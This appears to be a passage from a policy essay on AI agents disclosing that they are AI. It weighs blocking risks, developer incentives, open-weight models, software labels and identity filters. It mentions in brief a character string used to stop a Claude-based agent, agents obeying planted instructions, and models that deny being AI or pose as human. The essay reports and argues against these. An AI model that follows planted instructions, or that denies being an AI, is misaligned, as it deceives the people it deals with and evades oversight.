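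A second objection is that agents that declare themselves can be blocked or manipulated. Mastodon.social suspended Andy, and Wikipedia's editors stopped TomWikiAssist with a string of characters aimed at Claude. People who know that they are negotiating with an agent might try similar tricks to get a better price. But an agent can say that it is an AI without naming the model it runs on. The record that Penny proposed has a recommended field for the model's name. Filling it in helps both investigators and attackers, so an agent that handles money might sensibly leave it empty. Hiding is also a weak defence when timing alone can expose an agent, as it did on Bluesky. An agent that obeys instructions planted by a stranger is unsafe to use whether or not it declares itself.

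Being blocked is the more serious problem, and it affects some developers more than others. If one developer trains its agents to declare themselves and its rivals don't, customers who lose access or sales as a result can switch. The developer then loses business for being honest, and a larger share of the agents in use hide that they are AI. A law that applies to every provider, like Article 50, removes much of this disadvantage. Without one, a developer has more reason to adopt the no-denial rule than the first-contact rule, because the no-denial rule doesn't affect its customers until somebody asks whether an agent is AI.

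Open-weight models pose a problem that neither customers nor legislators can easily solve. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to claim to be human. They may not even need to, because they can choose a model that rarely discloses that it is an AI. The model that did so least often in Diep's tests acknowledged it in 2.8% of its answers as a professional. Training models to disclose will not stop a determined fraudster, but neither will any other safety measure that developers train into open models. That is a poor reason to leave disclosure out of models whose users don't want to deceive anyone.

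Finally, Astral worries that if honest agents declare themselves, people will assume that undeclared accounts are human. In the invented network of 1,000 accounts, this raised the risk from an undeclared account only slightly. The effect could be worse when people ask directly. If well-known models never deny being AI, people will learn to believe a voice that says "No, I'm a person", and the remaining liars will benefit from that trust. The remedy is to make clear that the answer "yes, I'm an AI" is nearly always true but "no" proves very little. A parent who receives a ransom call should hang up and ring the child, whatever the voice claims to be.

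### A habit or a setting

A declaration can also come from the software around the model, as with Bluesky's bot label, in which case it doesn't depend on what the model writes. A regulator can check for the label without talking to the bot, and filtering software can read it. By contrast, a model trained to say that it is AI does so only some of the time, and a new persona may change how often.

Software is worse than a trained agent at handling unexpected situations. A label on an agent's Bluesky account doesn't tell a plumber that an AI wrote the email he received, and a fixed notice can't answer a worried person who asks during a phone call whether they are talking to an AI. Software that adds "sent by an AI" to every message would also label messages the user had rewritten by hand. In principle, a trained agent could tell these cases apart.

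Gausen and colleagues describe a filter that falls between the two. It detects questions about identity and either supplies a truthful answer or blocks an evasive one. A developer can update the filter without retraining the model, although carefully worded messages may get past it. Its value depends on who runs it. If an operator uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can run the filter there, and the operator can't switch it off. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the model, the filter and the label.

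For an agent that runs on its developer's servers, it makes sense to split disclosure between software and training. Software should set bot flags and email headers, because these have fixed formats and there is no benefit in relying on a model that may forget them. Training should teach the model not to deny being an AI or pose as a human, with a filter as a backup. When the agent first contacts someone, software should add a standard notice if the developer knows the channel, and disclosure should otherwise be left to the model's judgement.

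The two kinds of declaration could then make up for each other's failures. By Astral's count, about 41% of the agents it tracked on Bluesky lacked the bot label. If unlabelled agents failed to answer honestly half the time, a person who checked the label and then asked would still not learn that an agent was an AI in about 20% of cases. This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes the two failures are unrelated, and an operator who leaves the label off on purpose is also likely to tell the model to lie.
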